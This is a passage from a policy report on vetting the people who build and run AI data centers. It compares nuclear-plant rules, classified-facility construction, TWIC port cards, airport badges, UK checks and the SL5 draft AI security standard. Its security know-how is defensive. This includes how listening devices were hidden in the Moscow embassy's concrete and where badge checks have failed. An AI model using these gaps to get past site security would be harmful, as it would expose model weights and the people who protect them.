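Britain takes a somewhat different approach at Hinkley Point C in Somerset, where the French company EDF is building two large reactors and the workforce has grown to more than 10,000. Vetting for work on sensitive British sites usually starts with the Baseline Personnel Security Standard. Contractors have asked for it in job advertisements for Hinkley, often with a drug and alcohol test.

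The standard covers identity, the right to work, three years of employment history and unspent criminal convictions, meaning those a person must still disclose under British law. It is a pre-employment check and does not include a search of intelligence files. It still covers much more of a construction worker's past than subpart K, under which an American employer building a reactor may never ask where an electrician has worked.

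Hinkley has not yet made the change that Vogtle did, since EDF does not expect the first reactor to run until around 2030. As EDF prepares the plant for fuel, more jobs are likely to need national security vetting, which does draw on the records of the Security Service, Britain's domestic intelligence agency.

### What would count as fuel at an AI site?

An AI campus also becomes more dangerous to leave open at a certain point in its construction. An empty hall has no model weights to steal, so an owner could reasonably set looser requirements for the people pouring its floor than for those who will later work beside running servers. The nuclear rules support that approach, and Vogtle shows that it can work one building at a time, as long as a real barrier separates the finished part from the rest.

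The arrival of chips is a safer threshold than the arrival of weights. The NRC's reasoning at Vogtle would favor waiting for the weights, because new servers, like fresh fuel, do not yet hold what attackers most want. But the comparison is weak because a rack of AI servers can cost millions of dollars and is worth stealing on the day it is delivered. Someone could also tamper with a server before the weights are on it.

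The arrival of nuclear fuel is also easier to see than the arrival of model weights. Fuel comes by truck under guard, on a date everyone involved knows, whereas an operator could load weights into a hall over a network for a test while electricians are still finishing the ceiling.

The comparison fails more seriously for changes hidden inside the building. Before a reactor can start, its owner must show that each important safety system works. A sabotaged pump may well fail that test, and quality inspectors keep records of who installed what. A microphone in a wall or an extra connection on a network cable does not stop anything from working, so a power and cooling test would not reveal it, and stricter vetting afterwards would not remove it. The rules for building classified facilities cover this problem much more thoroughly.

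An AI owner who copied the nuclear timetable exactly would therefore start background checks too late for some trades. A useful idea in Subpart K is to decide who needs checking by what they build. On an AI campus, that would include people who work on network cabling, door controls, alarms and anything that another crew will soon cover up.

### Does drug testing serve security?

The nuclear industry treats drug use as evidence about trustworthiness as well as safety. A worker with an expensive addiction may need money, and anyone who knows about the addiction, such as a dealer, can threaten to tell her employer. Someone who brings synthetic urine to a test is also willing to deceive the people responsible for security. In 2025, 293 people were caught cheating on drug tests, which may be stronger evidence about their honesty than about their drug use.

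However, the tests detect only certain substances, which a spy can avoid. Marijuana can show up for weeks after regular use, so a positive test is weak evidence of impairment at work and even weaker evidence of disloyalty. New Mexico and Michigan, which both have Stargate campuses under construction, allow adults to use marijuana. Nuclear plants don't have to test for fentanyl, although they can choose to. In the general workforce, fentanyl turns up about seven times as often in random tests as in pre-employment ones, so a single test at hiring would miss many users.

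Testing would add little direct cost at an AI megasite. Random testing at the nuclear rate would mean 3,500 tests a year for a steady crew of 7,000. At $200 each, including lost working time, they would cost $700,000 a year, on a project worth billions. Losing workers could cost more. If applicants failed at the general workforce's rate, an owner that tested 7,000 would turn away about 300, at a time when electricians are hard to find. Many contractors already test before hiring, so part of that loss already occurs.

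Safety alone justifies testing crane operators and people who work on high-voltage equipment. As a security measure, testing makes most sense for guards and for technicians with regular access to servers, because they stay long enough to be picked for random tests. The owner would probably learn more about a pipefitter who is on site for three weeks by calling her last two employers than by testing her.

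## Could AI sites use government clearances or port and airport badges?

Government agencies search intelligence files or the terrorist watchlist to vet millions of people, from intelligence analysts to dockworkers. Commercial screening firms can't search either. Under current law, a private AI campus mostly can't enroll its workers in government vetting programs, though it could copy some of their methods.

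### From job offer to clearance

A security clearance is a government decision that a sponsored person is eligible to see classified information. In the United States, a Secret clearance covers information whose release could seriously damage national security, and a Top Secret clearance covers information whose release could do "exceptionally grave damage".

Suppose an electrician gets a job maintaining an intelligence agency's computer rooms. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants, describe up to six steps:

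1. She receives a conditional job offer, and a federal agency sponsors her for a clearance.
2. She fills in a detailed questionnaire and gives her fingerprints.
3. The agency checks her identity, citizenship and credit, and searches law enforcement databases. It may then give her an interim clearance.
4. An investigator verifies her answers, collects records and, for some jobs, interviews her and people who know her.
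5. A government adjudicator reads the file and decides whether she is eligible.
6. The government enrolls her in continuous vetting, which means automated checks of records that go on after approval.

The adjudicator applies national guidelines on 13 subjects, including foreign influence, debts, drug use and criminal conduct. The guidelines leave room for judgment, so an old debt that an applicant is paying off needn't disqualify them. Some agencies add a polygraph test, and one agency may accept a risk that another would refuse.

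Clearance investigators look much more closely at foreign ties than do the commercial firms that vet data center crews. Applicants report relatives abroad, foreign travel and foreign business interests on a questionnaire, and investigators can compare the answers with government files. Only US citizens can hold a clearance, apart from rare exceptions for limited access.

Continuous vetting of a clearance holder covers terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and information held by her own agency. She must also report certain changes in her life and update her questionnaire every five years. A nuclear plant, by comparison, may wait up to five years before rechecking a worker's criminal record.

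### The need for a sponsor

To get a clearance, the electrician needs a sponsor and a job that requires access to classified information. She can't apply for one herself, and her employer can't request one just to learn more about her. Her employer also needs government approval, called a facility clearance, and can't sponsor itself for it.

Model weights don't meet this test, however valuable they are. They are a company's trade secrets, and they are classified only if the government has a legal basis to classify them and does so.

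Government work on a campus would justify clearances for only some of the staff. If an agency paid to run classified programs in one hall at Abilene, it could sponsor the technicians who work there. It would have little reason to sponsor the pipefitters in the next hall, who have no need to see anything secret. The government also examines foreign ownership before it grants a facility clearance, which could complicate approval for projects with foreign investors, such as Stargate.

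Agencies vet many people who never see classified information. Some hold "public trust" positions, in which misconduct could harm government operations. But as Walsh and colleagues explain, this vetting is for people who work for the government or on its behalf, so it doesn't cover workers building a private campus.

Building on federal land might avoid the problem. Contractors' staff who need regular access to federal buildings for more than six months must usually have a government identity card, which requires a basic background investigation. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centers. Whether the rule would apply to a company's own building on leased land probably depends on the lease.

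### How much the clearance agency can handle

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95% of federal background investigations. Its backlog fell from about 259,000 cases in September 2024 to 101,000 in March 2026, then rose to 121,000 by June, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees vetting reform across the government, called the increase "concerning".

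A companion document, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), puts the June backlog at more than 152,000. The larger number may include 27,000 follow-up investigations prompted by continuous vetting alerts, which would explain most of the difference. Investigators therefore divide their time between these follow-ups and new applicants.

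In the same quarter, DCSA took an average of 57 days to investigate cases in the tier that includes Secret clearances and 82 days in the tier that includes Top Secret. Applicants wait much longer, because an investigation can't start until the paperwork is complete and an adjudicator must decide afterwards. For contractors' staff, the whole process takes an average of 197 days for Secret and 243 for Top Secret, according to DCSA figures published by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. Adjudication takes about half of that time.

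| Stage, for contractors' staff | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

These averages cover all cases, whereas older figures usually left out the slowest tenth, so comparing the two would exaggerate any slowdown. Delays are not new, though. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that agencies had missed their time targets for nearly every phase. The average time for a first Top Secret clearance also increased between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

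The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people start work after a preliminary check, before the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. In mid-2026 this check took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk jobs and 24 for high-risk ones. That is close to the two weeks that a commercial check for an Amazon badge can take.

DCSA charges more for deeper investigations. In fiscal year 2027, it will charge agencies outside the Pentagon $197 for Tier 1, its most basic investigation. In recent years, the investigation for a Secret clearance has cost a few hundred dollars. The one for Top Secret has cost roughly $5,000 to $6,000, largely because it includes interviews. The Pentagon normally pays for its contractors' clearances.

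DCSA was receiving 10,000 to 11,000 new applications a week, or more than half a million a year, when David Cattler, its director at the time, discussed the backlog in The Cipher Brief's *A background check logjam is a national security problem*. The 7,000 people who came to Abilene each day would have added less than a week's worth of applications, so DCSA could probably absorb one campus, though several at once would be harder.

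The greater problem is that a worker who stays on a site for two weeks would leave six months before her Secret clearance arrived. Tradespeople might also make more mistakes on the forms, which ask for years of job and address history. DCSA already sends back 2.9% of cases for problems such as missing fingerprints, and each takes an average of 12.5 days to fix.

AI may shorten the wait for a clearance, but applicants would still need a sponsor. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a DCSA official described software that makes "little tiny decisions" and passes the results to a person.

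### The bugged embassy in Moscow

Clearances cover people who will see secrets. The government also has to control the people who build the rooms where others will read those secrets, and its experience in Moscow showed how badly this can go wrong.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on terms for building new embassies in each other's capitals. Soviet workers began constructing the American office building in Moscow in 1979. Soviet factories cast many of its concrete columns, beams and floor slabs off-site, where American inspectors couldn't watch. US officials expected some bugs but thought their technicians could find and remove them before anyone moved in.

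American technicians found listening equipment built into the concrete of the new US embassy in Moscow, where no one could remove it without damaging the structure. In 1985 the United States stopped the work and sent the Soviet crews away. The shell stood unfinished for years while officials argued about whether to tear it down. In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the US ambassador drawings of the bugs, but American officials couldn't be sure that the drawings showed everything.

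The top two floors were eventually replaced with four new ones. American workers with clearances built the new floors from materials shipped from the United States under guard. The building opened in 2000, more than 20 years after construction began.

The Soviets controlled the workers, the factories and the ground around the building, and no hostile government has that control over an AI campus in Texas. But the campus could still have the weakness the Soviets exploited. Rosendin's electrical modules, for example, come from off site, and an inspector at Abilene would find it hard to see inside a sealed one. Someone who wanted to tamper with a module would need access only to the factory.

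### How the government builds classified rooms

Sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) are rooms where people may handle some of the most closely held American intelligence. Intelligence agencies now build them under Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), issued in 2010, and its technical specifications. The SL5 draft standard for AI security borrows from these rules.

Before work starts, the agency must have a construction security plan. It covers who may work on the site, how guards will control entry, and how the builders will protect drawings and materials. An accrediting official approves the plan and later decides whether the finished room is fit to use. A site security manager enforces the plan during construction.

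The requirements for workers depend on the country and the task:

| Location | General construction | Finish work |
|---|---|---|
| United States | US companies using US citizens or "US persons" | The same |
| Abroad, lower threat | Normally US companies using US citizens | Americans with Secret clearances |
| Abroad, higher threat | Normally US companies using US citizens | Americans with Top Secret clearances |

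"US persons" include permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. The official can allow other foreigners to work on a site in the United States if the plan includes extra precautions. Finish work includes closing up walls, sealing wallboard and painting. The rules abroad are stricter for this stage because it is the last chance to hide something inside a wall or to find it.

For domestic projects, the rules don't require an ordinary electrician or plasterer to have a clearance. The security plan may call for background checks, identity checks at the gate, searches of people and vehicles, and a ban on cameras. If the crew is renovating a building where secret work continues, barriers must keep them away from that work, and workers without a clearance need an escort to enter a working SCIF.

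Abroad, the agency can also use construction surveillance technicians, Americans with Top Secret clearances who know both the building trades and how spies hide devices. They watch the crews and inspect the work. Guards with clearances control the gate.

Materials need protection too. Inspectors can check some items thoroughly, such as a plain sheet of plywood, and release them to a locked storage area, but the inside of a sealed electrical unit is harder to check. For sites abroad, buyers therefore choose such units at random from American suppliers, so nobody knows in advance which one will go to the site. They then keep the chosen units under guard.

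AI owners can use many of these methods without anyone's permission. They can choose cable and door controllers at random from a supplier's stock, photograph every wall before a crew closes it, and hire inspectors who know where devices are likely to be. A wall inspection also works even if the person who built the wall gave a false name, so it may be a better use of money than a deeper background check on every drywall installer.

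Doing this for a whole campus would be much harder. Many SCIFs are single rooms or suites, while Abilene's eight buildings cover about 4 million square feet. Surveillance technicians couldn't watch all of that, but they could watch the network rooms, the cable routes and the halls that will hold model weights.

Requiring workers to be US persons, as the nationality rule does, would be legally safer than requiring citizenship, because US persons include all the groups that federal law protects from citizenship-status discrimination. Other discrimination claims would still be possible. J.E. Richards' request for US citizens at QTS DH5 resembles the rules for classified construction, which may be a sign that a government customer was involved.

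### The port worker's card

The Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) is probably the closest existing model for vetting an AI construction crew. Congress created it in 2002 for people who need to enter secure areas of ports and ships without an escort, including dockworkers, truckers and builders. About 2.3 million people held one in December 2025, according to GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026).

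A pipefitter who needs a TWIC takes her identity documents to one of roughly 530 enrollment centers, where staff fingerprint her. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) then checks her against criminal, immigration and terrorist-screening databases. Some crimes, such as espionage and murder, disqualify an applicant permanently, while others, such as robbery, do so only for a number of years. She can appeal a refusal and in many cases ask for a waiver.

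The port worker's card, the Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC), costs $124 and lasts five years, and TSA keeps checking the holder's records throughout that time. TSA advises people to apply at least 60 days before they need the card, though many cards arrive sooner. Citizens, permanent residents and some other foreigners can apply. Nobody calls applicants' former employers, looks at their debts or asks about contacts with foreign governments.

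Because the card belongs to the worker, she can take it from one port to the next without repeating the check. Her employer doesn't pay for a new search each time it hires her, whereas Microsoft's suppliers may have to. This would suit data center crews, who also move between sites.

The card's main weakness is how it is checked at the gate. TSA cancels the cards of people who become ineligible and puts the card numbers on a public list. An electronic reader can check that list and compare the holder's fingerprint with the one on file. But of the roughly 3,400 port facilities covered by the rules, only cruise terminals must use readers. Elsewhere, guards can just look at the card. GAO heard of a worker who used his father's card to get in after TSA had canceled his own.

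Coast Guard inspectors recorded 83 TWIC violations and 888 less serious deficiencies from fiscal year 2019 to 2024. TWIC rules make up 9 of the 179 points on the inspectors' checklist, yet they accounted for 38% of all violations at these facilities. The Coast Guard reported that at least 99% of facilities complied, but that figure excludes the deficiencies. Inspectors have had to check cards by eye since a 2024 change to TSA's computers made their handheld readers useless.

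One committee of port officials told GAO that replacing more than 100 of the readers had cost $500,000. The readers also slow down traffic and often fail to recognize the fingerprints of people with dirty or chemical-stained hands. Dirty hands would cause the same problem on a construction site, so an AI campus might do better with a camera that compares faces.

An AI company can't send all its builders to get a TWIC, because applicants must state that they need one for port work or certain other transport jobs. But some builders will already have the card, especially in Louisiana, where many pipefitters work on refineries and gas export terminals. Anyone can check a card against the list of canceled cards, and TSA offers a free phone app for this. Meta's contractors at Hyperion could already accept a valid TWIC as extra evidence about a worker, as long as they confirmed that the card belonged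 to the worker.

### Airport badges

The most important airport badge gives unescorted access to secure areas such as the aircraft ramp. TSA and the airport share the vetting. The airport takes the applicant's fingerprints, checks their FBI record against a list of disqualifying crimes, and checks their work authorization. TSA looks for links to terrorism and for immigration problems. Federal rules require both to finish before the applicant gets the badge, as Roth (2016), then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress.

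Each airport sets its own charges for badges. There is no national processing time, and a badge may take from a few days to several weeks. The badge usually works only at the airport that issued it, so a worker who moves to another airport must apply again.

The inspector general's 2015 audit of more than 900,000 active workers found 73 whose names were linked to terrorism in government files but whom TSA's vetting had missed (The Washington Times, 2015). TSA didn't have access to every category of terrorism-related record. Such a record doesn't prove that someone is dangerous, and 73 is fewer than one worker in 12,000. Still, the case shows that a government check can miss information that another part of the government already has.

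The same audit, DHS OIG (2015), found that TSA relied on airports to check criminal records and work authorization but did little to make sure the airports did these checks properly. Thousands of records used for vetting were incomplete. Some had only an initial for a first name, or no Social Security number.

More than a decade later, in November 2026, the inspector general reported similar problems, including airports that had issued badges before TSA finished its checks. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* that TSA failed to enforce its screening rules at about 20 airports.

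In one case, an airport gave a worker a badge in November 2023, and TSA told the airport in December that it should not have. The airport did not cancel the badge until the following May, after 177 days, according to Bureaucracy Times' *TSA Let Uncleared Airport Workers Access Secure Areas, Watchdog Finds* (2026). TSA had been unable to confirm that the worker could legally work in the United States. Nothing in the account suggests that the worker was a threat.

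Some airports broke the rules for up to 1,082 days. TSA gave six of the airports warnings, counseling or requests for a correction plan, and fined none of the six. An airport short of baggage handlers has much the same reason to issue a badge early as a contractor short of electricians. If AI sites adopted a government check, they would also need a gate system that keeps each badge inactive until the result arrives.

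### Britain's two lighter checks

Britain's Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which contractors at Hinkley Point C have asked for, is a set of instructions for employers. No government agency has to approve the worker, so a private data center owner can run equivalent checks on everyone. The basic criminal record certificate cost £21.50 in 2025. The whole process often takes a week or two, depending mainly on how fast former employers reply.

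The Counter-Terrorist Check is for people who work close to public figures, have information useful to terrorists, or need unescorted access to certain sites at risk of attack. It adds a questionnaire, a fuller criminal record check and a search of the Security Service's files. Applicants must normally have lived in Britain for at least three years, which would exclude many newly arrived migrants.

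The worker needs a sponsor for this check, as she would for an American clearance, but her job doesn't have to involve secrets. In principle, that makes the check a better fit for an electrician at an AI campus. UK Security Vetting, a government agency, carries out the check and aims to finish most cases within 25 working days. In January 2023 the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported that the agency had been missing its targets.

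The British government already gives data center owners advice on vetting. *People risks for owners* (2023), from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), recommends the same personnel checks for contractors as for employees. It warns that tight hiring schedules create pressure to skip checks, and that some contractors stay for years with little or no re-screening. The advice is voluntary and doesn't give owners access to the Counter-Terrorist Check.

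### The options side by side

| Check | Main searches | Typical time | Price | Open to a private AI site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial check | Court records and commercial databases | Days to two weeks | Often under $100 | Yes |
| Nuclear access authorization | FBI record, watchlist, three years of jobs, credit, references, psychological test | Must use results within 30 days | Plant pays | No |
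| Secret clearance | FBI and other government files, credit, foreign ties | 197 days for contractors | A few hundred dollars | Only with a sponsor and classified work |
| Top Secret clearance | The same, with interviews | 243 days for contractors | About $5,000 to $6,000 | Only with a sponsor and classified work |
| TWIC | FBI record, immigration status, terrorism databases | Up to 60 days or more | $124 | Only for workers who already have one |
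| Airport badge | FBI record, work authorization, terrorism databases | Days to weeks | Set by each airport | No |
| UK baseline standard | Identity, right to work, three years of jobs, unspent convictions | One to two weeks | £21.50 for the criminal record certificate | Yes, as an equivalent check |
| UK Counter-Terrorist Check | Baseline checks, fuller criminal record, Security Service files | Target of 25 working days | Sponsor usually pays | Only with a sponsor |

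A TWIC costs about the same as a thorough commercial check and includes fingerprinting, a search of terrorism databases and years of monitoring. It doesn't cover work history, which nuclear plants and British employers consider worth checking. An AI-site credential could cover both if the government searched its files once and contractors called each worker's last few employers.

### What law a new credential would need

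To use the FBI's files, AI data centers would need a law like those that cover nuclear plants, ports and airports. The only one they have is a 2004 law on private security officers, which lets the employers of some of their guards request FBI checks through participating states.

A state could act without Congress, because a 1972 federal law lets state legislatures require fingerprint checks for particular jobs or licenses, subject to the US attorney general's approval. A state agency receives the FBI record and makes the decision. Texas could in principle do this for people who enter AI halls without an escort, but the check would not cover the terrorist watchlist, and other states might not accept the result.

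A national credential on the TWIC model would need an act of Congress that settled at least these points:

- which sites and which workers it covers, and from what stage of construction
- which agency decides, and which files it may search
- what disqualifies a worker, for how long, and how she can appeal
- who pays, and what happens to a site that ignores the rules.

Congress could save time by giving the job to TSA, which already has enrollment centers across the country, many of them in rural areas. TSA expected about 2.7 million TWIC transactions over five years, or more than 500,000 a year. If 20,000 people passed through a campus, they would add less than 4% to one year's total. An FBI policy published in May 2025 also lets agencies reuse fingerprints if they confirm the person's identity, so workers with a TWIC might not have to give theirs again.

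Even so, a new credential could take years. Congress passed the TWIC law in 2002, the first workers enrolled in 2007, and ports nationwide did not have to require the card until 2009. Crusoe, by contrast, had AI servers running at Abilene about a year after breaking ground. Agencies may also refuse to recognize each other's vetting. According to GAO, TSA explored letting TWIC holders use their cards at military sites, but the Pentagon's standards were too different.

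Congress can also let such a program lapse. High-risk chemical plants used to send the names of workers and unescorted visitors to the Department of Homeland Security, which compared them with the terrorist watchlist. The department was receiving about 9,000 names a month when its legal authority for the program expired in July 2023, and the plants lost access to the check.

No government appears to have proposed a credential for people who build or run AI data centers. The June 2026 presidential memorandum on partnerships with AI companies mentions help with vetting but doesn't create a badge or authorize new searches of FBI records. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. The paper drew on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society, who did not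 rank this vetting among the ten most important priorities.

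## What do proposed AI security standards ask of site staff?

Private AI companies can't use the government's vetting system for most of their workers, so the most detailed rules proposed for AI sites rely on companies to do the vetting themselves. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote these rules. It wants AI developers to be able to protect their systems from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of its draft standard, which no company has to follow. The group credits senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI among the contributors.

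Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft to counter an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft adds requirements to a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. Under NIST's catalogue, organizations must screen people before giving them access, but each can choose how.

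### The five Sensitivity Levels

Under the draft, a company assigns every job a Sensitivity Level based on how much access the job gives to protected models and to "security-critical infrastructure". The levels range from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of model weights.

People at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's questionnaire for security clearance applicants. A company can check the answers only against sources that private firms may lawfully use. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the applicant and people who know them.

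| Level | Vetting | Rescreening | What the worker agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Private SF-86 | Every 18 months | Non-disclosure agreement, monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Private SF-86 | Between 13 and 18 months | The same |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 | Between 13 and 18 months | Also reports foreign contacts, accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Private SF-86 and interviews | Between 13 and 18 months | Also gives notice of travel, accepts two-person approval |
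| SenL-5 | Private SF-86 and interviews | Every 13 months | Also follows rules for custodians, accepts restrictions after leaving |

Monitoring also increases with the level. At the lowest level, it means periodic criminal checks and audits of computer accounts. At the highest, the company closely watches what a person does on the most sensitive systems. A separate framework document defines the levels in detail and covers how to decide doubtful cases.

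Even SenL-1 is more demanding than Microsoft's standard check on suppliers' staff. Rescreening is also much more frequent than the five-yearly questionnaire that Walsh and colleagues describe for clearance holders, but a company can't match the government's continuous vetting between questionnaires. A company that rescreens a technician after 13 months may find a new conviction or debt, but it probably won't discover a meeting with a foreign intelligence officer.

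The private form is also weaker because an applicant who lies on it usually risks only losing the job, while lying on the government's form can be a crime.

### Two people in the Red Zone

A Red Zone is an area where a company may process or store protected models or secrets. Every computer on the protected network, including those in a remote office, must be inside one. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind someone else. They can't bring in phones, cameras or other wireless devices.

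Only people with SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company logs everything they do.

The two-person rule makes it harder for one bribed or threatened employee to act alone. The draft applies the same idea to computer commands by requiring two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, to approve operations on model weights. NIST's catalogue suggests rotating the pairs so they have less chance to conspire.

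Inside a building, the rule's value depends on what "present" means. The draft doesn't require two technicians to stay within sight of each other. The eight buildings at Abilene average about 500,000 square feet, so two technicians could spend a night in one without seeing each other.

The draft also uses one scale for both physical access and access to model weights. A technician who only replaces fans needs the same level to enter alone as someone who can approve a transfer of weights. This increases the number of people at the top level, whereas RAND's summary of its 2024 report advised companies to reduce the number authorized to access weights. A company could follow both the draft and RAND's advice by giving SenL-5 technicians no login to the systems that hold weights, though the technicians could still touch the machines.

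### A technician, a cooling engineer, a cleaner and a repair crew

A server technician works on the racks, so he needs SenL-5 or an escort. Because he can't bring a phone or camera, he can't video-call the manufacturer about a fault he doesn't recognize. The two-person rule may require no extra staff on a busy day shift, since his colleagues are already in the hall, but a night shift that normally has one technician would need two.

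A cooling engineer may spend most of her time with chillers and pumps outside the Red Zone, where she needs no escort. Her level is harder to settle, because the draft is meant to keep models available as well as secret, and a company could reasonably treat the cooling plant as security-critical and give her a high level. The draft leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression equipment that several Red Zones share.

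Many AI servers are cooled by liquid, with pipes running up to the racks. If a pipe leaks at night and the engineer who responds doesn't have SenL-5, someone who does must go in with her. The escort rule makes no exception for emergencies, so a company would need to write its own for firefighters and paramedics.

Cleaners have no reason to open a server, but they may spend hours near hundreds of them. Cleaning firms often have high turnover, and many cleaners would leave too soon to justify vetting them, so a company would more likely escort cleaners than vet them. It could also schedule cleaning for hours when enough SenL-5 staff are in the hall, or have its technicians clean the most sensitive rooms.

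A chip maker's repair crew is the hardest case because its members may stay only a few days, some may come from abroad, and they bring tools and spare parts. An escort can see which machine they open but may not recognize an altered circuit board.

Other parts of the draft help with this. Companies must inspect critical hardware, for example with X-rays or electrical tests, before first using it. The AI chips must reject any firmware (the basic software built into a device) that the manufacturer hasn't signed. A dishonest employee of the manufacturer who can get altered firmware signed might still get past both measures. The draft also assigns Sensitivity Levels to outside developers' staff, a group that could include engineers who visit regularly.

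### How many escorts a site would need

The draft doesn't set a ratio of escorts to visitors, so any estimate has to assume one. Suppose 300 workers without SenL-5 are in Red Zones on each shift, perhaps because the company is refitting part of a hall while the rest keeps running. If one escort can watch five people, the site needs 60 escorts per shift, or 120 over two shifts. If work continues seven days a week and each escort works five days, the company must employ 168 escorts, plus cover for holidays and sickness.

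| Workers per escort | Escorts per shift | Over two shifts | Staff needed for seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 60 | 84 |
| 5 | 60 | 120 | 168 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 280 |
| 1 | 300 | 600 | 840 |

The right ratio of escorts to workers depends on the work. One escort may be able to watch ten painters in an open corridor, but could not follow five cabling technicians behind five different racks. If the two-person rule means that each group needs two SenL-5 holders, these escort numbers double. At one pair to five workers, the site would employ 336 escorts, about a third of the permanent staff that Oracle expects at Abilene. Groups that work close together could share a second escort, which would reduce the total.

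Escorting also takes up the time of the most thoroughly vetted people on the site. Escorts at the Vogtle nuclear plant only had to be in the fitness-for-duty program and have some extra training, while an AI company's escorts would have to go through interviews and yearly rescreening.

Vetting regular visitors, too, would often be cheaper than escorting them. The government's investigation for a Top Secret clearance costs around $5,500, and private vetting to SenL-5 might cost about the same. If an escort costs $50 an hour, that would pay for 110 hours of personal escorting, or about 14 eight-hour days. A repair engineer who needs her own escort and comes for three weeks a year is worth vetting on cost alone. If one escort covers five people, the break-even point rises to about 69 days each, so most temporary workers would be cheaper to escort.

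Escorts couldn't cover a whole construction crew. With one escort for every five people, the 7,000 who came to Abilene daily would have needed 1,400 escorts, more than the permanent staff. A company building beside data halls already in operation would have to keep the crew out of the Red Zone with a solid wall and a separate entrance. The draft allows for this with Black Zones, areas that may be in the same building but have no network path to protected information.

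### No rule for the people who build the hall

The draft requires the Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling to form a continuous barrier, with soundproofing and shielding against radio signals, and allows windows only where safety codes require them. It contains no vetting rule for the crews who build the zone.

A company might find rules for site workers by following the draft's references. The draft adopts an "applicable subset" of ICD 705, the government's rules for classified rooms. ICD 705 covers who may work on the site and how to supervise them, but Thiergart and colleagues don't list the parts that apply, and the requirements they summarize concern the finished room.

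They also replace government clearances with SenL-5. ICD 705 requires clearances for finish work abroad, so a company building abroad that applied the substitution literally would have to vet plasterers to the same level as custodians of model weights.

The draft's flow-down requirement also leaves the question open. Companies must pass security requirements on to "relevant" subcontractors, but the guidance comes from a NIST publication on supply chains for computer systems. An owner could argue that this covers the firm installing network cables, but a drywall subcontractor could just as easily argue that it doesn't cover him.

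The omission is surprising because the Task Force chose to start with things that take years to arrange, and it lists facility construction among them. Some of the halls that will hold protected models in 2028 are probably under construction now. If a company later decides to turn one into a Red Zone, it can interview every technician, but it may have no record of who closed up the walls.

One reason may be who took part in the project. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the think tank that hosted it, the Institute for Security and Technology, lists AI labs, data center operators, chip providers and national security leaders among the participants. The page describes a working group on personnel security but doesn't mention construction firms or unions.

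Other recent work on AI data centers also leaves out builders. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST published in July 2026, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building and the operations staff to a separate initiative. That initiative may eventually cover builders, since NIST has included facility construction and personnel security among the topics for a workshop.

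The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of sites that train frontier models. The think tank expects "sophisticated insider threats", but none of the six key gaps listed in the report's executive summary is about vetting. The analysis also assumes that one company owns the data center and is its only tenant. That assumption doesn't fit Abilene, where OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe would first have to agree whose standard applies to a technician.

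The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to NIST's existing controls. The SL5 draft takes this approach, so it may be the best place to add a rule for builders. The Task Force is working on the next version and on guidance for companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a MATS page for prospective trainees on the project.

### Doubts about private vetting

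The Task Force isn't sure that a private company can vet people well enough to reach SL5. The draft lists this as its first open question and calls its five levels the strongest "feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances. A company that wants stronger vetting may need classified contracts, information from the government or a new law.

The draft also doesn't settle how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, or whether companies can lawfully monitor staff closely enough in states such as California and Illinois, which restrict the use of personal or biometric data. It lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify a Red Zone, but leaves open whether this provides meaningful assurance. Whoever certifies the zone would be judging their own employer's work, and may be under pressure to open a hall on time.

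Because of these doubts, the draft doesn't rely on vetting alone. Besides the two-person rule, it requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the systems holding weights. The draft lets each company set the limit. At a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, copying a one-terabyte model over the network would take almost four months. The limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out the door, so it still matters who can enter.

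A working copy of the standard, which Thiergart and colleagues updated on 4 June 2026, changes the screening rule, though the copy may not be the official text. Its *Personnel Screening* page, from the SL5 Task Force, offers two options: a formal partnership in which the government investigates and decides, or the five Sensitivity Levels. The page describes the partnership as the stronger option, but one that may need a new law. The revised rule doesn't mention builders.

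Relying on the government would also make the Task Force's timetable harder to meet. The Institute for Security and Technology says the aim is to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so, but contractors wait an average of eight months for a Top Secret clearance, so a company would have to start vetting its technicians well before it knew whether it needed SL5.

### What government help could look like

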